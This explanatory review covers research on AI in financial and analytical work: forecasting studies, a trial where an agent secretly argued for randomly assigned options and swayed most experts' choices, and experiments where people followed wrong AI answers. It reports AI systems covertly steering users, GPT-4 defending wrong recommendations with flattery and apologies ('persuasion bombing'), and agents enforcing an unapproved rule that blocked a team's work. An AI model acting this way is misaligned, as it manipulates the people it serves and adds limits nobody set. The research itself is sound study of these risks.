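Xue and colleagues argue that ChatGPT in early 2023 mainly took over routine work and freed analysts' attention, while Mercury used it up by giving them more to read. They add that their study covered a longer period, with both busy and quiet times, while the ban lasted only four weeks.

Christ, Kim and Yip surveyed 190 sell-side analysts at 140 firms for *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (2025). The most common use of AI was summarising text. Sixty-three analysts named a lighter workload or lower costs as a benefit, while only 17 named more accurate forecasts. Fewer than 3% said AI was used mainly to produce independent forecasts.

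Other evidence fits the overload explanation less well. Shanthikumar and Yoo also studied the launch of AskResearchGPT, a generative AI system that Morgan Stanley built for its own research, and found results consistent with their main analysis. AskResearchGPT, like Mercury, is a specialised system that helps people find more material, so it should have done harm if such systems overload analysts.

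Kimbrough and colleagues found that AI eased decision fatigue, so it helped analysts when they had many forecasts to make. But Xue and colleagues found the largest losses among analysts who revised two or more forecasts in a day. These results don't fit a general claim that AI harms overworked analysts, though a difference between the tools could explain them.

Workload also doesn't explain the average gains in the other studies. If AI helps analysts who have time and hurts those who don't, the less busy analysts in the FactSet study should have improved, but they seem to have neither gained nor lost much (their estimated changes were +0.044, −0.020 and −0.066).

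How heavily analysts rely on AI may matter as much as which tool they have. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* found that moderate AI use made analysts' forecasts more accurate, but heavy reliance weakened the benefit. This could explain why one study found a gain and another found a loss. But analysts who are already struggling may rely on AI most, which would produce the same pattern even if the AI did them no harm.

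The proposed reconciliation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by giving similar analysts the two kinds of tool. The evidence so far supports the narrower conclusion that AI can help analysts forecast better when they use the time it saves to learn something new. A report with more sources is not evidence that they have done this.

### What analysts and their readers make of it

Analysts were cautious about using AI. In the survey by Christ and colleagues, 58% used it at least "a little", but the average answer was only 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). Xue and colleagues cite the same survey as showing that 58% were reluctant to adopt AI, which does not match Christ and colleagues' own account. Analysts' most common worry was accuracy or bias, at 55%. Some had caught AI tools summarising information incorrectly.

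Use has probably grown since. *Survey finds AI core to Wall Street research workflows* (CFOtech Australia, 2026) describes a survey of 529 finance professionals by Hebbia, a company that sells AI to the industry. In it, 93% were using or evaluating AI, but only 25% said their firm or team had fully integrated it. The 93% is not comparable with the 58%, because it includes people who were only evaluating AI, and because the respondents worked in banking and asset management as well as research.

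Readers may respond less to research written with AI. Bradshaw and colleagues studied Seeking Alpha, a website where mostly non-professional contributors publish stock analyses. Harvard's D3 Institute reports that AI-assisted articles rose from about 1.6% to 13.5% of the total after ChatGPT appeared, then fell steeply when the site banned them in 2023. Markets reacted more weakly to the AI-assisted articles, as they seemed to with FactSet reports.

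A weak reaction could mean that the articles contained little new information or that readers distrusted the style. The fall in trading on FactSet reports disappeared in the stricter month-by-month comparison, so there is little evidence about readers of professional research.

### AI forecasts against analysts' forecasts

The value of an analyst's own judgement also depends on how well AI can forecast alone. Early results were mixed. Li, Tu and Zhou (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, gave earnings press releases to GPT-4 and found its forecasts significantly less accurate than analysts'. They traced the gap to how GPT-4 handled text and numbers. Christ and colleagues describe another 2024 study, by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, in which GPT-4 read anonymised financial statements and correctly predicted changes in the next year's earnings 60% of the time, compared with 53% for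 analysts.

The two studies used different tasks. Predicting the direction of earnings is easier than predicting close to the exact figure, and analysts see more than a press release. GPT-4 is also much less capable than today's systems.

In a more recent test, Roberts (2026) reports in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, AI forecasts were closer than the analysts' consensus for 40 of 50 large companies. Samaya, a start-up that builds AI for finance, told Fortune in October 2026 that it could predict earnings better than Wall Street. Fortune and Samaya chose the companies from ten sectors, all due to report between 26 October and 5 November. Samaya forecast either revenue or earnings per share for each at least a day before the results.

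| Company and measure | Samaya | Consensus | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | $34.52bn | $34.77bn | $34.31bn |
| UPS, earnings per share | $1.65 | $1.62 | $1.67 |
| Palantir, revenue | $2.30bn | $2.18bn | $2.31bn |
| Permian Resources, earnings per share | $0.69 | $0.625 | $0.69 |
| Yum Brands, earnings per share | $1.42 | $1.49 | $1.56 |

If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a score of 40 or more would occur about once in 84,000 attempts. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, although the comparisons are not fully independent because companies that report in the same fortnight share the same economy.

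Samaya had some advantages in this test. A consensus averages forecasts that analysts made at different times, some perhaps weeks earlier, while Samaya could use news up to the day before. Companies also tend to report slightly better earnings than the consensus, partly because managers like to beat it. A system that had learned to add a little to the consensus could therefore win many of these comparisons without understanding much about the companies. But the consensus is usually harder to beat than a single analyst, because averaging cancels out some individual errors.

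Samaya's forecasts were worse than the consensus for Yum Brands, and for the revenues of Amazon and Google. Its chief executive, Maithra Raghu, told Roberts that the consensus tended to win for very big companies, which attract a lot of private research. Samaya had relied mostly on public filings, news and transcripts. The explanation is plausible, but Raghu is an interested party, and ten losses in one quarter are too few to confirm it.

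It does agree with a larger study of share-price forecasts. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao reports that an AI system beat most analysts at predicting share returns and did best when there was a lot of public information. Analysts did better when the forecast required knowledge of how a business or industry works, for example when a company was in financial distress or its value lay in assets such as patents and brands. Combining the analysts' and the AI's forecasts gave better results than the AI alone and greatly reduced the number of extreme errors.

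### When a person should change the forecast

Samaya's forecasts were closer than the consensus for 40 of Fortune's 50 companies. An analyst who replaced ten of Samaya's forecasts with the consensus at random would, on average, have improved two and worsened eight, leaving the closer figure for 34 companies. To do better than keeping all of Samaya's forecasts, the analyst would have had to be right about more than half of the replacements, when only one in five forecasts needed replacing.

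Averaging the consensus with Samaya's forecast would not have helped much either. In all five examples in the table, either both were on the same side of the actual figure or Samaya's forecast was exact, so the average would have been worse than Samaya's forecast in the four cases where Samaya's was closer. Averaging works best when people and machines make errors in opposite directions, which is more likely when they use different information.

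An analyst who rereads the filings the AI used and adjusts its figure because it feels too high will therefore probably make it less accurate, but one who has learned from a supplier that the retailer is cancelling orders has information the AI lacked and should change the forecast. The analysts in Shanthikumar and Yoo's study seem to have improved by looking for such information.

A person can also catch mistakes that have nothing to do with forecasting skill. *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026) describes a quarter in which an investment team used AI agents to study about 20 companies. Two sentences that one agent wrote as a working thought ended up in the team's official records, and later agents treated them as an approved rule until it blocked some of the team's work. This is one team's experience, but such mistakes can affect many companies at once,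 and someone who knows how the work should proceed has a good chance of spotting them.

None of these studies measured what happens when working analysts revise an AI's forecast by hand. In Cao's research a model combined the forecasts, and Fortune compared Samaya with analysts who had made their forecasts separately. A brokerage could find out by saving the AI's figure before the analyst changes it and comparing both figures with the company's results. It would then know which analysts improve the forecasts, and for which companies.

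## Who makes the judgement calls when an AI agent runs the analysis?

Many of the choices analysts make cannot be checked against later results, the way a change to an AI's earnings forecast can. One example is whether to judge a farm advice programme by yield per hectare or by yield per dollar spent. Herdagdelen and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in October 2026, to find out whether analysts still make these choices themselves when an AI agent runs the analysis. Fifty practitioners of causal inference (methods for estimating the effects of a programme or policy) analysed the same farm data with an agent. For each decision, the researchers randomly chose which of two options the agent would take, without telling the participants.

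### The farm programme and its five decisions

Participants acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advice programme, and the board had to decide whether to roll it out or discontinue it. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3–4%, but had not said how to measure productivity.

Suppose the advice raises yield per hectare by 6%, but farms that follow it spend 4% more on fertiliser and other costs. Yield per dollar then rises by only

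1.06 ÷ 1.04 − 1 = 1.9%

so the programme passes the board's test on one measure and fails it on the other.

The choice between counting every farm equally and weighting farms by output can matter just as much. If eight small farms producing 100 tonnes each gain 6%, and two large farms producing 1,000 tonnes each gain 1%, the average gain per farm is 5%, but the cooperative's total output rises by 2.4%.

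Analysts also had to decide whether to estimate the effect on the farms that had enrolled or on the full membership. They could use difference-in-differences (the method in the FactSet study) or compare the farms' productivity levels directly and adjust for other differences between them. The fifth decision was what to recommend to the board.

新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news account of the trial, describes the hidden instructions for the agent to treat its assigned side of a decision as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and make the strongest case the data supported. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change sides if the evidence clearly contradicted its assigned side.

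The coin toss lets researchers measure the agent's influence even though neither option is wrong. Analysts who ignored the agent's randomly assigned option would match it only half the time, so a higher rate suggests influence. A single match, such as both choosing yield per hectare, isn't enough because the analyst may have preferred that option already.

### How often analysts took the agent's side

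Over the four analytical decisions, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time.

| Decision | Options | Took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Each farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or full membership | 81% |

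Some of these matches would have happened anyway. Suppose that a share s of the decisions went to whichever side the agent took, and that analysts made the rest as if the agent had said nothing. Half of the rest would still match by luck, so

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86

which gives s = 0.72. This agrees with the researchers' own estimate that the agent's side changed the chance of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). In effect, the coin settled about seven in ten of the analytical decisions.

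The two options for which farms to cover look less evenly matched than the options for the other choices. The board was deciding whether to extend the programme, so the effect on all members seems closer to what it needed to know. An analyst could defend using only the enrolled farms, because estimating what farms that never signed up would have gained takes stronger assumptions. But if one option was better for the board, the agent did some harm by arguing for the worse one half the time, and 81% of analysts went along with the agent.

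Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). With only 50 participants, most of whom usually followed the agent, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. Experts scrutinised an agent's work more closely in the study by Ma and colleagues, but people who are good at catching mistakes may still accept an agent's choice when it contains no mistake.

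### Deciding before looking at the alternatives

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that on 77% of the decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. Many analysts probably had no view yet and so started from the agent's suggestion, much as people start from the first figure they see in anchoring. On 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, so these analysts may never have heard a case for it.

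Already having a view only somewhat helped analysts resist the agent's influence. In 38 cases, analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed, and 6% of the time when it agreed. The coin would have produced disagreement in about half of these cases, so the 60% is based on roughly 20 decisions. Even so, the gap is too large to put down to chance.

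One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code for it, then proposed changes to two of the plan's decisions and gave its reasons. The analyst accepted both changes in a one-line reply.

An analyst who had settled on yield per hectare could have asked the agent to repeat the calculation with yield per dollar, probably in a few minutes. If the two results fell on opposite sides of the threshold, the board would have learned that its decision depended on what it meant by productivity. Settling without that comparison is therefore premature in at least some cases, even if a good argument changed the analyst's mind and yield per hectare is a good measure.

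### From small decisions to the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation. When it favoured a roll-out, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the programme. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated this effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). They also estimated that the side the agent favoured made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support (p = 0.110). Neither result is statistically significant, but with only 50 people, neither rules out a sizeable effect.

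By that stage, analysts had less left to decide. With a threshold of 3–4%, an analyst whose estimate is 6% will usually recommend a roll-out, and one whose estimate is 1.9% usually won't. The agent had already influenced the estimate through the earlier decisions.

In a further analysis, the researchers predicted the recommendations using only the sides that the coin had assigned on the four analytical decisions. Their predictions were right for 82% of the analysts who recommended either a roll-out or discontinuation, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. The 82% is approximate because the analysis was exploratory and covered fewer than 50 people, leaving out those who recommended a one-year trial. Even so, it shows how an analyst could reject the agent's advice on the final question and still give the answer that the agent's earlier suggestions had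 made likely.

A manager who checks only the last step would miss this. So would a reviewer who looks for errors, because each decision is defensible and the code may be correct.

### What analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

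Of the participants, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and none suspected that the researchers had set the agent's side. Participants also rated their confidence from 0 (a coin toss) to 100 (staking their professional reputation on the answer). A client could not have used an analyst's confidence to tell who had exercised independent judgement, since those who had followed the agent on all four analytical decisions averaged 71 and those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73.

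The low number of participants who mentioned the agent shows that written justifications are a poor record of an AI system's influence, but not that participants were hiding it or had no idea where their arguments came from. They were answering a question about their reasons, and "yield per hectare is easier to compare between farms" is a reason no matter who thought of it. An analyst who learned the same argument from a textbook would not normally cite the textbook.

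### Were they persuaded or not paying attention?

Both explanations fit some of the results. The agent gave honest and relevant arguments, and analysts could repeat them later, which shows that many had at least read and understood them. About 40% of the analysts who held a view the agent disagreed with kept it, which suggests that they weighed what they read. But inattention is a natural explanation for the 39% of decisions on which analysts offered no position and asked no question.

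People can repeat an agent's argument without having been persuaded by it. Someone who accepted the agent's choice without thinking would still need to give a reason in the questionnaire, and the agent's reason would be the easiest to remember. Herdagdelen and colleagues don't determine which happened, writing that participants either "were persuaded or went along".

A future trial could test whether analysts are persuaded by an agent's arguments or just accept its suggestions, by giving some agents good arguments and others poor ones. If analysts followed good and poor arguments equally often, persuasion would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers could also ask each analyst to give the best case for the option they rejected, which should be easier for someone who had compared the options than for someone who had only accepted a suggestion.

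Persuasion would be the more reassuring answer, but only up to a point. A coin flip decided whether each analyst got an agent that argued for hectares or one that argued for dollars, and both groups mostly agreed with their agent. If the analysts were persuaded, it was by whichever case they happened to hear. A board that hires an experienced analyst presumably expects the analyst to know the case for both.

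A separate experiment suggests that people also follow an AI towards clearly worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday matters such as choosing a fitness tracker. Some of the advisers were secretly set up to promote an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers moved preferences by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of their users called them helpful. The participants were not professional analysts, and some of the advisers used established influence tactics that Herdagdelen and colleagues' agent did not. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an adviser's influence by its users' satisfaction.

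### An agent told to argue, and one that was not

The trial covered one task with synthetic data, and no real farm depended on the answer. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An agricultural economist with 20 years' experience might have a firm view on hectares and dollars before opening the data, and the trial cannot show how often such a person would give way.

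The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. Late registration gives researchers more room to adjust a plan to what they have seen. This is unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect, but it is another reason for caution about the borderline results on the recommendation. All three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic sells the agent they tested, though the main finding does not make the agent look good.

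A comparison in the same trial is more favourable to the agent. Eleven people chose to do the task without AI, and six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The gap in errors is much too large to be luck, but it may partly reflect differences in skill or working habits between people who chose to use the agent and those who didn't.

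If the agent did prevent errors, participants had good reason to rely on its code. But skill at coding gives an agent no special authority on whether a board should care more about land or money. Analysts who trust an agent on questions with a right answer may also trust it on questions without one, especially when both come up in the same conversation.

The most serious limit is that the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. An ordinary agent might have listed both options and asked the analyst to choose, but no group in the trial used one. To see what the agent would do by default, the researchers also ran it without an assigned side, and it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Random choices would produce any particular combination in about one run in 32.

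So the agent had strong defaults on this task. Nobody measured whether analysts would follow those defaults as often as they followed an agent instructed to argue. But the agent has to choose some measure before it can write the code, so its default will probably stand if the analyst doesn't question it.

### Same data, different answers

Before AI agents, researchers had already shown how much these judgement calls matter by giving many teams the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites seven of these many-analyst studies, including one on football referees and another on immigration and social policy. Independent teams testing the same hypothesis regularly reached conflicting conclusions. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) cites research that traced many of the differences to how the teams prepared and cleaned the data, which readers of a finished report seldom see.

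A client who commissions one report gets one answer from a range of possible answers and usually cannot tell how wide that range is. When several analysts work separately, their disagreement gives the client some idea. They would disagree less if they all used the same agent and accepted its defaults.

Suppose that analysts working alone split evenly and independently on the four decisions in the farm task. Two of them would make all four the same way only one time in 16. If both then used an agent with the same defaults and followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on any one decision

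0.86² + 0.14² = 76%

of the time, and on all four about one time in three. This assumes that an ordinary agent is as influential as the one in the trial.

### When AI agents are the analysts

Researchers have begun to repeat the many-analyst studies with AI systems in place of human teams, and so far the systems disagree quite a lot. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* varied the model and the wording of the prompt, and used a separate AI auditor to remove analyses with clear methodological failures. Its results varied about as much as those of the human studies, according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later paper on the choices agents make. Changing the model, or the persona it was told to adopt, changed the results even among analyses with sound methods.

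*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex 20 times each on the immigration question. Codex used as wide a variety of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code produced nearly three times as many distinct versions of the statistical model. Both agents' estimates broadly matched the human consensus. A prompt that gave the agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts, whereas human analysts with such views had produced biased estimates from the same data.

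The agents in that study were less dependable when turning the estimates into a claim about whether the hypothesis was true. The farm trial found the opposite pattern in people working with an agent. The agent strongly influenced their methods but had less influence on their final recommendation. The board's threshold may explain some of the difference, because it gave analysts a fairly clear rule for turning an estimate into a recommendation.

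*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* found that results varied between runs of the same model with identical instructions and settings. It recommends running an analysis many times with models from at least two providers. The study may overstate how much a current agent's results would vary, because its models had only one attempt to write code, while agents normally correct their code after seeing the output.

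These findings seem to conflict with the farm trial, where the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. One likely reason is that the studies measured different things. The farm trial recorded five broad choices with two options each, while the immigration study counted every distinct specification. Two analyses can both use yield per hectare and still exclude different unusual farms. An agent may also vary more on some tasks than on others. Neither result shows that AI generally makes analysts uniform, or that it never does.

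### Less noise or hidden uncertainty?

Some uniformity would be welcome. If two cooperatives run the same programme and one analyst measures hectares while the other measures dollars, the results may look different only because the analysts chose different measures. A common default removes this variation and makes the results comparable. Clients are also better off if the answer does not depend on which analyst did the work.

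But a shared default removes only the variation between reports. The programme in the example still raises yield by 6% per hectare and 1.9% per dollar, and the second figure is just as relevant when ten analysts all report 6%. A board that reads all ten reports will probably think the answer is more certain than it is. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that many teams using the same model can produce this kind of false consensus.

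The loss can be large even for questions that have a right answer. If the errors in ten forecasts are independent, averaging the forecasts cuts the error variance, the average squared error, to a tenth. Suppose instead that half of each forecast's error variance comes from a default that all ten analysts share. Averaging removes none of that half and nine-tenths of the other, which leaves

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55

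of the original variance. Two independent forecasts would leave 0.5, so the ten are worth slightly less than two.

How likely this is depends on how many analysts use the same system. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 20% used coding agents at least weekly. Of those, 86% used Claude Code and 31% used Codex, so only about one respondent in six used Claude Code regularly. The share using coding agents was higher among economists, at 39%. The survey recruited people by offering access to Claude, which may have attracted its existing users, and adoption has probably grown since. Even analysts who use the same product can get different defaults, because companies replace the underlying models every few months.

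Agents also make it easy to show how much an answer depends on the analytical decisions behind it. The four decisions in the farm task can be combined in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A person might need days to run them all, but an agent could do it much faster and tell the board how many of the estimates clear the threshold. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* points out that the same ability makes selective reporting easier. An analyst who wants a roll-out can run all 16 and show the board only the most favourable estimate.

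Sixteen versions would still cover only the decisions someone had thought to list. According to *ForkSCOPE*, about a third of the 1,120 items that researchers recovered from AI-run analyses were not on their list of standard choices. In one example, an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

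## Do people check less when an AI gives them an answer?

Both options in the farm trial were defensible, so analysts who followed the agent had no mistake to catch. Other researchers have given people wrong AI answers and recorded how often they noticed the errors. Most participants were students or members of the public answering short questions, but one of the earliest experiments tested management consultants on a realistic business case.

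### Consultants with GPT-4 in 2023

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026, first released in September 2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Of these, 373 had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential to grow, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong answer if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and files.

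They randomly gave some consultants GPT-4, others GPT-4 with a short course on how to prompt it, and the rest no AI.

| Group | Correct | Average time | Coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and course | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The shorter times do not prove that consultants checked less, because GPT-4 also saved them time on writing. The extra wrong answers are better evidence. Most consultants without AI found what they needed in the interviews. Those with AI had the same interviews, so many of them accepted an error they could have caught. The course may have made this worse, though the difference in correct answers between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

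Consultants with GPT-4 alone saved about seven minutes each, and 14 more of every 100 gave the wrong recommendation. That is a saving of

6.8 ÷ 0.139 = 49 minutes

for each additional wrong answer. In the group that took the course, it was 47 minutes. No chief executive would want to back the wrong brand to save 49 minutes of a consultant's time.

The researchers had picked a task that GPT-4 failed, and the consultants had no chance to discover this beforehand because they had done their practice case without AI. The other 385 consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, which GPT-4 was good at. Those with AI completed about 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders scored their answers more than 30% higher. A consultant who trusted GPT-4 on both kinds of work would often have been right to. Reading the interviews was still an easy precaution on a question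 that mattered to the client.

BCG did not reward consultants for finishing early. Everyone who made an honest effort, except the bottom 5% of performers, received recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, and the firm told supervisors about the top 20%. About 28% of the recommendations in the brand task were wrong, so most of the consultants who made them must still have received recognition. They had a reason to avoid doing very badly and a chance of praise for doing very well, much like the sell-side analysts whose pay hardly depended on ordinary differences in accuracy.

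A reviewer would have struggled to spot the wrong recommendations. Graders who did not know the right answer scored the recommendations for coherence, and they gave higher scores to consultants with AI. Among wrong recommendations, AI raised scores by about 1.4 to 1.8 points after adjusting for other differences.

This is strong evidence about consultants because the participants' task was close to their normal work. It is weaker evidence about current AI systems because it covers one misleading case, mostly junior staff, and the GPT-4 of April 2023. A current system might well notice the clues in the interviews. Consultants would then have less reason to check this case, but they would still need to know which cases the new system gets wrong.

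### When consultants challenged the answer

Some of the consultants did question GPT-4. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a follow-up study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues on 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output while choosing between a fictional company's clothing brands. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified GPT-4's responses.

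When a consultant asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics and arguments for its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of claims to credibility, data and friendly language. The researchers call this *persuasion bombing*.

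Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, which matches the number who had GPT-4 in the original brand task (125 with the course and 119 without). If these are the same people, only about 30% challenged GPT-4's answer in the chat. Others may have checked it against the spreadsheet or the interviews without typing anything, so 30% is a minimum for the share who checked.

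Asking an AI system to defend its answer is a useful check only if it defends right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the system stands by 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. When it stands firm, the chance of error is still 30%. If it stood by 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, a firm reply would reduce the chance of error to

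(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%

The consultants seem to have been closer to the first situation. They could argue with GPT-4 at length and feel they had checked its answer thoroughly, yet learn very little about whether it was right.

Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that the research used a 2023 model and doubts that the case had one correct answer. The first objection is fair, but the second is less convincing because 84.5% of the consultants without AI independently chose the answer that BCG considered correct. Downes also argues that language models imitate how people respond when asked to validate their work, which may explain GPT-4's replies but doesn't make them better evidence.

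It is also unclear how much the replies changed consultants' minds. The logs record what GPT-4 wrote, but measuring its influence would require a comparison with a system that admitted its mistakes. A system that changed its answer whenever anyone objected would be no better as a check, because it would also drop correct answers.

Too much agreement from an AI does not always make people's decisions worse. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,500 people made 30 economic decisions with help from a model that measurably favoured their existing views. The advice still improved their accuracy on questions with an objective answer.

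### Right and wrong answers to short puzzles

In the BCG case, the AI was always likely to mislead. To see whether people can tell good answers from bad ones, researchers need to give them both. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in three experiments at the Wharton School, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer.

In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people give the tempting answer of 10 cents. Checking that answer takes a few seconds, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

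Participants could choose whether to ask GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, and 238 of them had access to an AI. Those with access asked it about slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

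The 79.8% figure overstates how often the AI caused mistakes. Participants without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the tempting answer, so some of those who "followed" the AI would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Having the AI still helped on average. It was wrong about half the time, and people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. If participants had used a more or less accurate AI in the same way, the accuracy a at which it would have made no difference is given by

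71.0a + 31.5(1 − a) = 45.8

so a = 0.36. An AI that was right more than 36% of the time would have raised their average score. This is partly because they were not very good at the puzzles themselves. Wharton Executive Education (2026) also notes that not all cognitive surrender is harmful.

Participants could have done much better by checking each answer, but they were not paid for correct answers and may have expected GPT-4o to be reliable on such simple puzzles. It is therefore hard to call skipping the checks unreasonable from their point of view, though a client who needed the right answer would have wanted them to check.

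The experiment shows that people often fail to tell right AI answers from wrong ones, even when checking is easy. The 80% figure probably doesn't carry over to working analysts. They know more about their subject and have more at stake, but an error in a valuation is much harder to find than one in a puzzle about a bat and a ball.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave then tested conditions that resemble the pressures on analysts. In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds for each puzzle and others had no time limit. In the third, with 450 people recruited online, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got no payment for accuracy and no feedback. Everyone in both experiments also answered one randomly chosen puzzle without AI.

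| Result | No time limit | 30 seconds | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% | 80.0% | 57.7% |

The last two rows cover only puzzles on which people asked the AI for help.

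The deadline made people less accurate, but it did not make them turn to the AI more often. They consulted it on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 54% without a limit, perhaps because typing a question also takes time. They followed a smaller share of its right answers but not a larger share of its wrong ones, though the difference between these two changes could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

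The deadline did make it harder to correct the AI. Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments and looked at cases where someone asked the AI and got a wrong answer. Under time pressure, the share who rejected that answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6%, while the share who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about eight points, to 14%. So some people had time to become suspicious but not to work out the answer.

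An analyst on a deadline may still be right to rely on AI. Among people who used it for at least two puzzles, those with a 30-second limit got 71% right when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong. The average without AI was 33%, so good advice raised accuracy by about 39 points and bad advice lowered it by about 20. With no time limit, good advice raised accuracy by 33 points and bad advice lowered it by 27. Good advice helped more under time pressure, and bad advice did less harm, because people would more often have been wrong without the AI. These people chose to use the AI, so the comparison with everyone's average is rough.

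Payment and feedback had a clearer effect on checking. With them, people rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% without them. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of AI.

They did not stop being misled. When the AI was wrong, people with payment and feedback solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% without AI. The AI's mistakes therefore cost them about 19 points, while the corresponding loss in the other group was about 12. People who were trying harder could solve more of the puzzles themselves, so they had more to lose from bad advice. An AI that was wrong half the time no longer helped them on average. (These comparisons are approximate, because the figures without AI come from a single puzzle per person.)

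Gideon Nave told Wharton Executive Education that a good AI system helps people when it is right and does not harm them when it is wrong. Payment and feedback brought people closer to that standard, but they still fell well short of it.

The experiment cannot show what payment would do alone, because everyone who got it also got feedback. Someone who follows the AI and immediately sees "incorrect" learns that it makes mistakes, even without payment. Analysts rarely get feedback so quickly. If an investment bank started paying for accurate forecasts, its analysts might still have to wait months for a company's results to find out whether they were right. BCG's consultants had career incentives but no immediate feedback, and many still missed the error, though their task was too different for a direct comparison.

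### Trust and critical thinking in a survey

Experiments on short tasks do not establish how people behave in their own jobs. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, which Riva and colleagues summarise, 319 knowledge workers reported how much critical thinking they did when using generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

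The survey cannot show that trust makes people careless, although this result fits that idea. An easy task, such as reformatting a table, may lead a worker both to trust the AI and to think little about its output. Thinking critically could also reduce trust, because someone who does so will find more of the AI's mistakes. Others may have checked the AI carefully for months, found it reliable on a certain kind of work, and sensibly stopped checking.

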